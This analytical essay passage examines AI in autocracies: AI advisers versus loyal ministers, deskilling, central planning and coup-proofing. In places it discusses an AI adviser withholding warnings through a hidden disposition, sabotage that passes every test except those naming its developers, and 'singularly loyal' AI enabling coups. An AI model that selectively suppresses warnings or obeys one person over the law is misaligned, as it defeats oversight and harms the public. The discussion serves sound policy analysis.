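An AI system may not be very accurate at detecting dangers to the ruler. It can draft a budget or compare harvest reports well, but generals planning a coup do not usually write their plans down where software can read them. The system would also have few examples to learn from, and frightened people leave misleading records. If it detected only 60 percent of real dangers, it would be no better at this task than the mediocre minister, however well it performed on other work.

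A stronger point is that a program has no career. In Egorov and Sonin's formula, a program that gains nothing from a rival has an *R* of zero, so it has no reason to lie. Zakharov's officials hope that the next ruler will hire them, but this doesn't apply to a program, even though a successor might well keep it running. However, a rival can still reward the engineers who maintain the program, and the ablest engineers are the most likely to alter a warning without getting caught. A ruler who responds by hiring loyal but mediocre engineers will probably get a less accurate system, so he still has to trade ability for loyalty.

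A program can also fail to pass on a warning without a bribe, because of a design fault or a disposition that somebody has hidden in it, which later sections discuss. In the example, what matters is the combined chance that a danger gets reported, *a*(1 − *b*). The mediocre minister reports 60 percent of dangers. An AI adviser with an accuracy of 0.9 therefore beats him only while its chance of withholding a warning stays below one third:

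0.9 × (1 − *b*) > 0.6, so *b* < 1/3.

Greater accuracy raises this limit only a little. At an accuracy of 0.99, the limit is about 39 percent, and even a system that detected everything would be worse than the mediocre minister if it withheld more than 40 percent of warnings. Against the fair adviser, whose accuracy is 0.7, the limit for the 0.9 system falls to 22 percent. The same limits apply to the ruler's doubts about whether the system has been corrupted. If he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that somebody has corrupted it completely, he is safer with the mediocre minister.

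### Can the ruler check?

Experience is a poor way for a ruler to learn whether an AI system will warn him of threats, because one suppressed warning in a bad year is enough to end his rule. A more promising way is for his staff to feed the system clear signs of an invented plot and see whether it raises the alarm. A system that withheld a third of its warnings at random would pass eight such tests in a row only about 4 percent of the time.

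Deliberate sabotage is harder to detect by testing than random failure. A system that withheld warnings only when its own developers were among the plotters would pass every test that did not include them as plotters. The ruler also needs someone to write the tests and report the results honestly. He could give this work to two teams that do not know each other, or to a foreign firm with no interest in who governs, though such a firm might be hard to find.

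AI might be more useful for checking an able minister than for replacing him. Egorov and Sonin find that a council of two advisers lets the ruler appoint abler people, because each adviser is less sure that a lie will succeed. Higher stakes still lead the ruler to appoint less able advisers, but from a higher starting level of ability. An accurate AI system could serve as the second adviser.

Suppose the able minister from the earlier example sees danger. He knows that an independent AI system will detect a real danger nine times out of ten and that the ruler will act on its warning. His lie now succeeds only if the danger is real and the system misses it, a chance of about 7 percent. With the same pay and punishment as before, he would want a reward of about 82 years' pay instead of 3.7. Few rivals could offer that much. The ruler gets this benefit only if the minister cannot interfere with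 the system, and an able minister is better placed to interfere than a poor one.

### What weak ministers do with good advice

Even when an AI adviser is honest and accurate, officials whom the ruler picked for loyalty may decide what to ask it and which answers to take to him. Suppose the mediocre minister passes on the system's warnings only when he sees the danger too. If the two judge independently, the ruler hears of a danger only 54 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6), and his yearly risk is 9.2 percent, which is higher than with the minister alone.

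If the minister instead passes on every warning, both the system's and his own, the ruler hears of 96 percent of dangers and his risk falls below 1 percent. But he also hears a false alarm in nearly half of all safe years. Doing better requires someone who can judge which warnings deserve attention, and that is the kind of ability the ruler was trying to do without. He could read the system's reports himself, but that would take up his time, and he may lack the expertise to assess them.

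Carrying out good advice takes ability too. An AI system might correctly advise a ruler to devalue the currency over a weekend, but a weak finance minister could still let the news out the day before. AI probably helps most when one signature is enough to put a decision into effect.

### Better advice and the cost of repression

Good advice could weaken one part of the spiral. A ruler who has killed his opponents would still fear for his life, but he would no longer have to accept poor judgement to stay safe. His regime might remain brutal but make fewer mistakes, and so avoid some of the disastrous wars and economic campaigns that end such regimes.

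Surveillance works against this. In Egorov and Sonin's model, more effective repression makes a ruler less likely to face a new challenger. It also narrows the conditions under which the peaceful path, on which winners spare losers, exists. On every other path, it leads rulers to choose weaker human advisers, because power is worth more to someone who rarely faces a challenge. If AI helps the police suppress opposition, as the evidence on facial recognition in China suggests it can, it may push a ruler into the spiral while AI advice protects him from some of the harm.

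Excellent advice could even encourage repression by itself. In the model, a ruler spares his opponents only because he may one day lose to someone who will judge him by his record. If his adviser never missed a danger, he would never lose, so a bad reputation could not hurt him, and he would kill his rivals to avoid the trouble of further challenges. No real system is that accurate, and at more realistic levels of accuracy the effect could go either way, since a ruler who survives most challenges also gains less from preventing them.

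AI also changes how useful able officials are to a ruler. Zakharov finds that dictators hire incompetent subordinates more often when they gain less from competence, and Bai and Zhou give the same reason for Mao's purge. A ruler who believes that software can supply the analysis has less reason to keep an economist or a general he distrusts. He may dismiss them even if the software is only moderately good, and would then have nobody left who could tell him when it was wrong.

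## Loss of skill and local knowledge in an automated administration

A ruler who appoints able officials and keeps them can still lose their expertise by automating their work. An engineer who stops calculating reservoir levels because software does it may have forgotten how by the time the software fails. An automated system can also lack local knowledge because no one passed it on. If a canal keeper has never told anyone that one of his gates leaks when the water is high, no system in the capital will allow for the leak.

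### Doctors who had got used to AI

Some of the best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

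Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Other changes may explain part of the drop. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier and the patients different. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, which is hard to explain by a loss of unaided skill alone. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against blaming AI alone. An editorial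 on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results reassuring.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the tool and grew less focused without it. If so, they still knew how to find adenomas but looked less carefully. A hospital could probably correct inattention faster than it could reteach a lost skill, but either problem can lead a doctor to miss an adenoma.

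### Learning a task with AI help

Experiments on learning give firmer evidence, because researchers can decide who gets help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27. They also did not work significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

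The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how to find them. This should worry a ministry, since the people who supervise an automated system mainly need to notice when it is wrong.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how participants used the assistant. The four who let it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39 percent. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have preferred to ask questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what participants would remember a year later.

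*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, which people solved alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

A supervisor may be unable to see a loss of skill in the finished work. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one has learned from it. Yao followed 10,419 users of an online practice site from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them reached major competitions that ban AI and watch entrants in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to avoid practising.

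### What carries over to a ministry

Research on civil servants has looked mainly at output, habits and opinions. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland that measured how AI affects performance in complex tasks, but not what staff could do afterwards without it. Sturdy and Dobson report in *Generative AI rollout in government* that AI could save an estimated two working weeks, or slightly less, per person a year, based on a British trial with 20,000 civil servants. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) drew on 31 interviews in eight administrations and found that officials often use commercial AI tools outside official channels. A ministry may therefore not know which of its staff already depend on AI.

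The Polish doctors resemble officials who review files that software has already screened. Both look for something uncommon among routine cases, and both may pay less attention if they expect the software to find it. But examining a bowel mostly takes sight and concentration, while setting a water quota takes law, arithmetic and some knowledge of the farmers. The doctors also kept practising throughout, whereas an official whose task the software has taken over completely gets no practice, so his skill could decline more than theirs.

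A programmer also learns of many mistakes within seconds because the code fails to run, whereas an official who wrongly refuses a permit may never hear about it, particularly in a regime where complaining is risky. Even before automation, the official may have learned less from his work than a programmer does, and he is also less likely to notice his skills declining.

Some skills are not worth keeping. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform brief *When GenAI changes the task, what happens to the worker?* (2026) argues that deskilling and upskilling usually happen together, because automation removes repetitive effort and makes judgement more valuable. A treasury loses little if its clerks can no longer add long columns by hand, but it still needs people who would notice an absurd total and could keep paying pensions if the system went down for a month.

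### Why juniors matter

Officials usually acquire judgement by doing simple work first. A junior who checks 500 irrigation claims learns what an ordinary claim looks like, and may later spot a strange one at a glance. If software checks the claims instead, the ministry has to find another way to train the person who will check the software.

The shortage takes years to show. Suppose a ministry has 60 qualified inspectors, two of whom retire each year. If it automates the entry-level work and no new inspectors qualify, 30 remain after 15 years, all of them very experienced. If the ministry then resumes training, which takes ten years, only ten of the original inspectors will be left when the first new ones qualify. A ruler who worries about surviving the next year has little reason to pay for inspectors whom his successor will need.

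*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why statistics may miss a loss of skill. Data on AI adoption mostly record how people use skills they already have, while controlled experiments measure learning but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning across the economy, and the question remains open.

### Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge

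Training cannot supply knowledge that only people in one place have. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that such knowledge is the main obstacle to central planning. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has all the knowledge that an economy needs. It exists in scattered pieces, which are incomplete and often contradict one another.
2. Much of this knowledge is not scientific. It concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship, and may be useful only briefly.
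3. Economic problems arise from change, so somebody has to act on this knowledge quickly.
4. Statistics leave it out because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details.
5. The "man on the spot", who knows the circumstances, should therefore take the decisions that depend on them.

The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that he can get this knowledge from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise, although few know why. But a government office often has no prices to go by. If farmers receive water by quota, a canal keeper cannot tell from any price that a district downstream needs the water more. Leaving decisions to local people therefore works less well inside an administration than in Hayek's market, so a ruler has a better reason to centralise them.

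AI is most directly relevant to the claim about statistics. A planner in 1945 had to add up figures from thousands of canals to get a total he could use. A modern system can keep a separate record for every canal gate and update it each minute, so it has much less need to lump different things together.

### Lange's computer

The Polish economist Oskar Lange defended central planning in the 1930s against the objection that nobody could solve the thousands of equations it would require. He proposed that planners find the right prices by trial and error, raising prices for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that computers had made this defence much simpler. He said he would now answer Hayek with "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

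Faster computers are a good reply to the objection about equations, but Hayek's essay makes a different objection. A computer can solve equations only after somebody has supplied the numbers in them. If the ministry believes that a canal carries 100 units of water when it carries 70, the computer will produce the wrong allocation, however fast it is.

Lange conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that the market would have to confirm computed forecasts of what consumers want. He was more confident about long-term investment, where he thought present prices were a poor guide and mathematical planning was essential.

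### Scott on local know-how

The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), focused on practical skill rather than facts. He used the Greek word *mētis* for know-how that people acquire through long practice in a particular place. One of his examples is the advice Native Americans gave settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. This rule delays planting when spring comes late, which a fixed date would not do.

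Scott also argued that states change the world to make it easier to record. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easier to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, but later plantings did worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that fed the soil. In Scott's account, the worst disasters of state planning required not only this kind of simplification but also overconfident planners, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. A centralised regime is likely to meet the last two conditions even before it adopts AI.

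The maize rule suggests that some local know-how is easier to transfer than Scott's argument implies. Once someone has put the rule into words, an AI system can apply it to satellite images of oak trees. A keeper's ability to tell from the sound of a gate that it is about to jam is harder to write down, although an AI system with a microphone might learn to do the same from enough recordings.

### Whether AI moves the knowledge to the centre

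Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI able to do all the cognitive work that people can would favour central control in two ways. It would turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and it would let headquarters process far more of that data.

Their model compares a firm whose local managers control their own assets with one whose headquarters controls everything. While local knowledge cannot be moved, local control is better, because headquarters can do nothing with a café's ovens if only the manager knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Once AI can transfer the knowledge, the answer depends on how much is gained by coordinating. Suppose there are *N* local units and headquarters can process *K* of them. If the units are alike, central control is certain to be better when

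*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

Here *λ* is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and *α* is the share of that value the manager could get without headquarters. With ten canal districts and *α* = 0.2, coordination has to roughly triple the value of local effort (*λ* > 3.1) if the capital can process only four districts. If AI lets the capital process all ten, coordination has to raise that value by only about a quarter (*λ* > 1.24). Canals that share a river probably exceed that lower threshold easily, since water taken upstream is unavailable downstream.

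Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, a chain whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. They also point to rising concentration in American industry, which other researchers have linked to spending on information technology. This evidence is about firms, and most of it predates recent AI. A firm that centralises badly can lose money and close, while a ministry that does so may go on for decades.

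### Knowledge that does not exist yet

A deeper objection is that people create some knowledge only by acting. A keeper finds out how much water a cracked gate will hold back by closing it, and two farmers may discover what an extra day of water is worth to them only when one offers to trade. Until then, a system has nothing to collect. In a column that Addis Fortune (2026) reprinted, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have changed the debate over central planning, but he also notes that Hayek's essay is as much about creating information as about using it. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* similarly treats market outcomes as a result of people's choices and actions, and distinguishes knowledge from information.

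A defender of central control can reply that an AI system can also learn by acting. It could close each gate slightly at night, measure the result and learn about the crack without asking anyone. This works for gates because small trials are easy to run and sensors measure the outcome. It works less well for finding out what water is worth to a farmer, because nobody, including the farmer, knows that until he has to make a real choice.

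People may also have good reasons to keep what they know to themselves. Suppose a keeper could spend ten days finding leaks and save water worth thirty days' wages to his village. If the village keeps half the gain, the search is worthwhile. If the capital cuts the village's allocation by whatever he saves, he does better to leave the leaks alone. This can happen without anyone falsifying a report. Economists who studied Soviet factories called it the ratchet effect, because a manager who revealed spare capacity received a higher target the next year.

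Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have a model in which central control weakens managers' incentives to learn about local conditions, but they expect the gains from coordination to outweigh this loss as AI improves. A ruler could pay local people for useful discoveries, but he would have to convince them that he would not use the discoveries against them later. AI may therefore collect most of what local people know today and leave them with less reason to learn anything new.

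### An irrigation office before and after automation

An invented province with one reservoir and twenty canals shows how these effects combine. Each canal has a keeper who sets its gates. In a normal year the keepers coordinate poorly, upstream villages take too much, and 85 of every 100 units of water released reach the crops. The government then installs depth gauges and an AI system that sets all the gates from the provincial capital, and the figure rises to 95.

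One spring, floods leave a thick layer of silt in the canals for the first time since the gauges went in. The gauges estimate flow from the water level. Silt raises the canal bed, so the same reading now means less water, and the system keeps the gates too far closed. A keeper would see the dry fields and muddy canal within days.

| Who runs the canals | Normal year | Year of the silt |
|---|---|---|
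| Keepers alone | 85 | 70 |
| AI system, with keepers who can overrule it | 95 | 65 |
| AI system, with no keepers left | 95 | 40 |

The keepers who work with the AI system do slightly worse in the bad year than those who work without it, because they are out of practice and slower to distrust the gauges. If such a year comes once in twenty years, the AI system delivers an average of 93.5 units of water a year with keepers and 92.25 without them. An accountant could easily conclude that the extra 1.25 units a year don't justify twenty salaries.

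But suppose the province goes hungry whenever fewer than 60 units reach the crops. Without keepers, the chance of hunger is 5 percent in any one year, and the chance of at least one hungry year in twenty is about 64 percent. With keepers, both chances are zero in this example. Automation has raised the average harvest but added a risk of the kind of disaster that can lead to protests.

Better engineering could reduce this risk. Satellite images would show the crops turning yellow, and a system that compared them with the gauge readings might raise the alarm in time. An unusual year can also favour the centre. If the gauges still work in a drought worse than any on record, the main problem is sharing water among twenty canals, which the keepers never did well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI systems can fail in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions may be better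 in turbulent periods, but they expect fewer such cases as AI improves.

### When AI keeps expertise and when it uses it up

AI could preserve expertise that centralised regimes often destroy. If a ruler purges his water ministry, as Mao's regime purged able members of its Central Committee, the new staff may not know why their predecessors opened a certain gate every April. They could look this up in a system that stored each decision and the reasons for it. But officials would have to record their real reasons, and a gate operator who expects the system to replace him has little incentive to do so.

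Such a record also goes out of date. Canals silt up, farmers change crops and villages move their pumps. If 5 percent of the system's correct information about the canals becomes wrong each year and nobody updates it, only about 60 percent is still right after ten years. The record stays accurate longest where people still visit the canals and have authority to correct the record.

Training is possible without the old entry-level work, but somebody has to organise it. The consultancy Deloitte suggests that public bodies use simulations, as aviation and medicine do. A trainee could practise on a case like the year of the silt before she met one at work, and an AI tutor could ask for her decision before showing its own. Shen and Tamkin's results give some reason to expect this to work better than letting the assistant do the task, although their participants were programmers, not officials.

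A ministry might also have its staff work without AI on certain days. The Polish doctors did this and still found fewer adenomas, so occasional practice may not be enough. The ministry could at least measure how much skill its staff had left through supervised tests without AI, like those in Yao's competitions, though a ruler who has chosen his officials for loyalty may not want to know the results. For example, it could give inspectors twenty old cases each year, some with errors, and count how many errors they catch.

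Keeping skilled people at the canals also creates a political risk for the ruler. A keeper who can overrule the system during a flood can also overrule it in a normal year, perhaps to send more water to a relative. The ruler has to decide whether protection against a rare disaster is worth leaving that power with the keepers.

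## Officials and soldiers who pursue their own aims

Agency problems arise when officials and soldiers use their positions for their own ends. The harm to the ruler may be small, as when a canal keeper sends extra water to his cousin, but a general who uses an armoured division for his own ends can overthrow the ruler. These problems are harder to manage in a centralised regime because there is nobody to settle disputes between the ruler and his subordinates.

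In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik argues that dictatorships lack an independent authority that can enforce agreements between the dictator, his allies and the people who carry out repression. Suppose a dictator promises a general ten years in command and dismisses him after one. With independent courts the general could sue, and in a democracy voters could punish a leader who broke his promises. Under a dictatorship the general can only accept the dismissal or resist it by force. The dictator cannot rely on the general's oath either, since the general may keep it only while breaking it looks dangerous.

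Punishment also deters plotters less than it deters thieves. An official who steals tax revenue may still go to prison years later, but a plotter who succeeds takes control of the prisons. If a coup succeeds with probability *s*, its leader gains the prize *R* with that probability and suffers the penalty *F* only when he fails. The penalty deters him if

(1 − *s*)*F* > *sR*.

To deter an official or soldier who has even odds of success, the penalty for failure has to outweigh the prize. If he is 90 percent sure of success, the penalty has to be more than nine times as large as the prize.

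### Who removes dictators

Svolik collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The data exclude natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of the leaders lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
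| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not the army took part. His examples include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the overthrow of Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, by officers in 1966. McGovern (2016), using the same data in *Dictators Who Dominate*, reports that roughly two thirds of all dictators in the period lost power by non-constitutional means. Insiders therefore removed a little under half of all dictators. The median dictator served three and a half years, and about one in ten lasted twenty years or more.

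These figures cover leaders, and a regime can outlast a leader removed in a coup, as the Soviet one did in 1964. The categories also show only who removed the ruler, not what weakened him. In Romania in 1989, riots in one town led to protests across the country, and the army then refused to go on using force against the crowds. Within three days Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest. Svolik classes his fall as a popular uprising, but the uprising might have failed if the soldiers had kept shooting.

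### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A ruler can build a strong army and risk a coup, or keep the army weak and risk defeat by somebody else.

McMahon and Slantchev use a model to show when the enemies a general would face after a coup are enough to keep him loyal. If he takes power, he gets a benefit worth 1, while his present position is worth *b*. Attempting a coup costs him *c*. Let *p* be the chance that the coup succeeds and *t* the chance that the army then defeats the outside threat. Loyalty is worth *bt* to him and a coup is worth *pt* − *c*, so he stays loyal if

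*p* − *b* ≤ *c*/*t*.

A more serious threat lowers *t*, which raises the right-hand side and makes loyalty more attractive. The general bears the losses from the coup whatever happens, but he enjoys power only if he also survives the threat.

In the model, the chance of winning a fight depends on relative strength. Suppose all commanders are equally competent and the army is three times as strong as the ruler's guard, so a coup succeeds with probability 0.75. Let *b* be 0.4 and *c* be 0.1. If the outside threat is as strong as the guard, *t* is also 0.75 and the general rebels. If the threat is nine times as strong as the guard, *t* falls to 0.25 and he stays loyal.

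A ruler who knows that the threat is small can keep the general loyal by shrinking the army. Once the army is cut to 1.3 times the strength of the guard, the general no longer finds a coup worthwhile, but the army's chance of defeating the threat drops from 75 to 57 percent.

In the model, the danger to the ruler comes from misjudging the threat. If he expects the large threat and builds the large army, a general who knows that the threat is small will overthrow him. If he expects the small threat but faces the large one, his army will be loyal but have only about a 13 percent chance of stopping the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev expect such mistakes because soldiers assess threats as part of their job and usually have better intelligence than the ruler. They cite two studies that found that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in a crisis. This fits the model, but a war could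 also discourage coups for other reasons, such as patriotism.

AI might weaken the dilemma if it helped the ruler judge foreign threats as well as his generals do. It could, for example, count an enemy's tanks in commercial satellite images without the army's help. But much of the best intelligence comes from the army's radar, agents and intercepted messages, and generals who want a bigger budget have reason to exaggerate the threat.

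Soldiers who expect to keep their posts under the next government can also betray a ruler by staying in barracks during an uprising. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler.

### What protection against coups costs

Coup-proofing means organising the state's armed forces to make coups harder to carry out. One method, counterbalancing, uses other armed bodies, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force, as a counterweight to the regular army. De Bruin writes in *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this, but that it may have disadvantages.

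Other methods weaken the army itself. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) identifies four practices that differ between armies built for conventional war and armies built to prevent coups.

| Practice | Army built for war | Army built to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By merit | Capable officers risk demotion or punishment |
| Training | Frequent, realistic, with large units together | Restricted |
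| Command | Clear, with decisions left to officers in the field | Convoluted and heavily centralised |
| Information | Units share it with one another and with political leaders | The regime limits sharing |

Officers who can coordinate several units in battle could also coordinate them in a march on the capital. Talmadge finds that rulers who fear coups often hinder technical expertise among their officers, even when they need it against a strong foreign enemy. She expects this where political institutions are weak and relations between politicians and the army have been hostile. Earlier researchers had argued that such rulers encourage expertise, because expert officers better understand the risks of a coup.

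Her evidence is a comparison of North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975, which she calls an initial test of the theory. North Vietnam came very close to her model of an army built for war even though its party interfered heavily in military affairs, so political control does not always make an army worse. Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) also compares Iran and Iraq, which were at war from 1980 to 1988.

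The damage is partly reversible. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, found from declassified documents that Iraq's army fought much better in the later years of that war, after Saddam Hussein's view of the threats he faced had changed and he had altered all four practices. Some regimes also manage to trust their commanders. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that governments founded by rebels tend to last because leaders and commanders learned to share power during a long war. Rulers who lack that experience cannot easily gain it.

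### Subordinates who could become the ruler

Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) point out in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* that a subordinate in a dictatorship may take the superior's place, so the two roles cannot be treated as fixed. Economists who study how a superior can motivate a subordinate without enforceable contracts usually assume that they are.

"A Relational Theory of Autocracy", whose abstract appears in the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics' *Models of Autocracy* (2026), considers an agent who wants power for himself, unlike the adviser in Egorov and Sonin's work on viziers, who helps somebody else to take it. A competent agent produces more for the ruler but is more likely to win a coup. He is also more tempted to try one because he would be better at preventing coups once in office.

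Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* names the three resulting kinds of relationship between ruler and deputy after historical figures. Under the "Idi Amin Principle", the ruler has no regular right-hand man. This is likely when he is too incompetent to be confident of winning a fight for power, or when holding office is so lucrative that any deputy would want it. The "Molotov Principle" describes rulers who choose somebody neither too able nor too incompetent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. The "Atatürk Principle" applies to very competent rulers, who can risk appointing very competent deputies. Each label is based on a single well-known ruler, so the examples illustrate the theory without testing it.

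The theory does not deal with AI, but two opposite effects seem possible. A ruler who can get analysis and administration from software gains less from having a deputy and may prefer to rule alone, which would make the regime more personalist. But if AI also makes him better at detecting and defeating plots, he can, like a more competent ruler, risk an abler deputy, provided the deputy does not have equally good AI.

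### Red codes in Henan

Officials who operate automated systems can also use them for their own ends. In 2022, for example, Henan officials reportedly gave red health codes to bank depositors to keep them from a protest. The depositors had lost access to their savings at several rural banks.

Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, announced in June 2022 that its disciplinary authorities had punished five officials over the red codes, which had affected 1,317 depositors. The authorities said the officials had acted without permission. If so, this was a clear agency problem, but a city government embarrassed by a national scandal also had a motive to blame a few individuals.

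Without the codes, the officials would have needed police at stations and on roads to stop so many people, and some of those police might have refused or told others about the plan. With the codes, a few people with access to a database could do this remotely, without advanced AI. The codes reduced the number of people whose cooperation a local official needed, and he benefited from this before anyone in Beijing did. Digital systems can also record who changed what, so the capital may find it easier to catch such an official afterwards, if someone independent of him reads the record.

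### The argument that AI ends a ruler's dependence

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this reasoning to a whole state in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are mainly concerned with people who seize power, including in democracies, but they also expect the same technology to help a ruler keep it. The relevant part of their argument runs as follows:

1. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers.
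2. These people can refuse, and their reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders limits what a ruler can do.
3. Advanced AI could replace them.
4. Leaders could make that AI singularly loyal, so that it obeyed one person or office whatever the law required.
5. A ruler with such a workforce would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

The history of dictatorships strongly supports the first premise. If rulers did not need insiders, insiders could not have removed 205 of them.

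The second premise holds only some of the time. Romanian soldiers stopped shooting in 1989, but Chinese soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing the same year. Even a small chance of refusal matters when many people must carry out an order. Suppose twenty officers must cooperate and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all twenty will obey only 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). If AI replaces fifteen of them, the remaining five will all obey 59 percent of the time. Real officers watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others to refuse, or one execution may deter them all.

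In 2026, the third premise holds for some office tasks but not for a whole state. Emirati platforms renew certain licences automatically, while the first federal AI agents were meant to help staff. Forethought states that the danger depends on AI far more capable than that of April 2025, including systems able to run robots that fully replace soldiers, and that robots able to match people at every task require significant further progress. AI has improved considerably since April 2025, but people still arm, move and repair a modern army's machines.

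A ruler may not need to replace everybody, though. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A small automated force might protect a ruler against his own army, as a presidential guard does now. It would be equally useful to a minister who got control of it.

The fourth premise involves both engineering and politics. A government can already configure software to take instructions from a single office, but whether a highly capable system would reliably obey is a separate question. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since the public and other institutions will press for systems that obey the law. It gives three reasons why leaders might still obtain loyal systems: they already have legitimate authority to give orders, it is hard to specify when a system should disobey them, and a war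 or other emergency reduces scrutiny.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. In a centralised regime, the ruler may not need to exploit this ambiguity, because he can change the law. A system that always obeys the law would then restrain his generals but hardly him.

The conclusion therefore follows only for future AI that people cannot interfere with. When AI does only part of the work, as in 2026, a ruler can do without some subordinates but depends more on others.

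### Engineers, suppliers and the people who run data centres

A ruler who relies on AI systems needs specialists to build, update and power them, and these specialists may become as indispensable as generals. An engineer who can alter the targeting software of an automated army in effect commands troops of his own. The ruler therefore faces the guardianship dilemma again, because an AI system strong enough to protect him is strong enough to remove him if somebody else controls it.

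There are also far fewer of these engineers than there are officers, and a dozen people can plot together more easily than a thousand. If a new government would need the same engineers, they, like Paine's competent officers, have little reason to save the present ruler. In a crisis they could report a technical fault and wait to see who wins.

A ruler could adapt the four practices that Talmadge describes in armies to guard against sabotage by engineers. He could promote engineers for loyalty, forbid full tests of the system, require his own approval for every change and keep teams from talking to each other. Each precaution makes sabotage harder to organise but also makes faults harder to find, so the software might perform as poorly as South Vietnam's coup-proofed army did.

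Forethought would answer that AI can eventually do the engineers' work too. It considers the possibility that the head of an AI project gradually replaces human researchers with systems that obey only him. This would end the engineers' power, but it would also remove the last people able to tell the ruler whether the systems still obey him. The systems would also still depend on buildings, electricity and chips, which people would have to maintain at least until robots could. Until then, the soldiers who guard the data centre would hold much the same position as a palace guard.

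Buying from several suppliers is a more immediate remedy. Forethought recommends it to democratic governments as protection against coups, and a dictator could use it for the same purpose. If three firms each run a third of the automated police, no single firm can disable the whole force. But the systems then have to work together, and a regime with few engineers may not have three firms to choose from.

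A foreign supplier is less likely to want to take the ruler's place, but it can withdraw updates or obey sanctions imposed by its own government. Kazakhstan's state fund reduces its dependence on foreign suppliers by running SKAI on its own servers, but this makes it rely more on its own staff.

### A new elite that owes everything to the leader

New subordinates can help a ruler if they have no power base of their own. The political scientist José Kaire makes this point about China in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026). One of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If these firms produce an elite whose success depends on the leader, he could rely on it instead of established insiders. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this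 goes.

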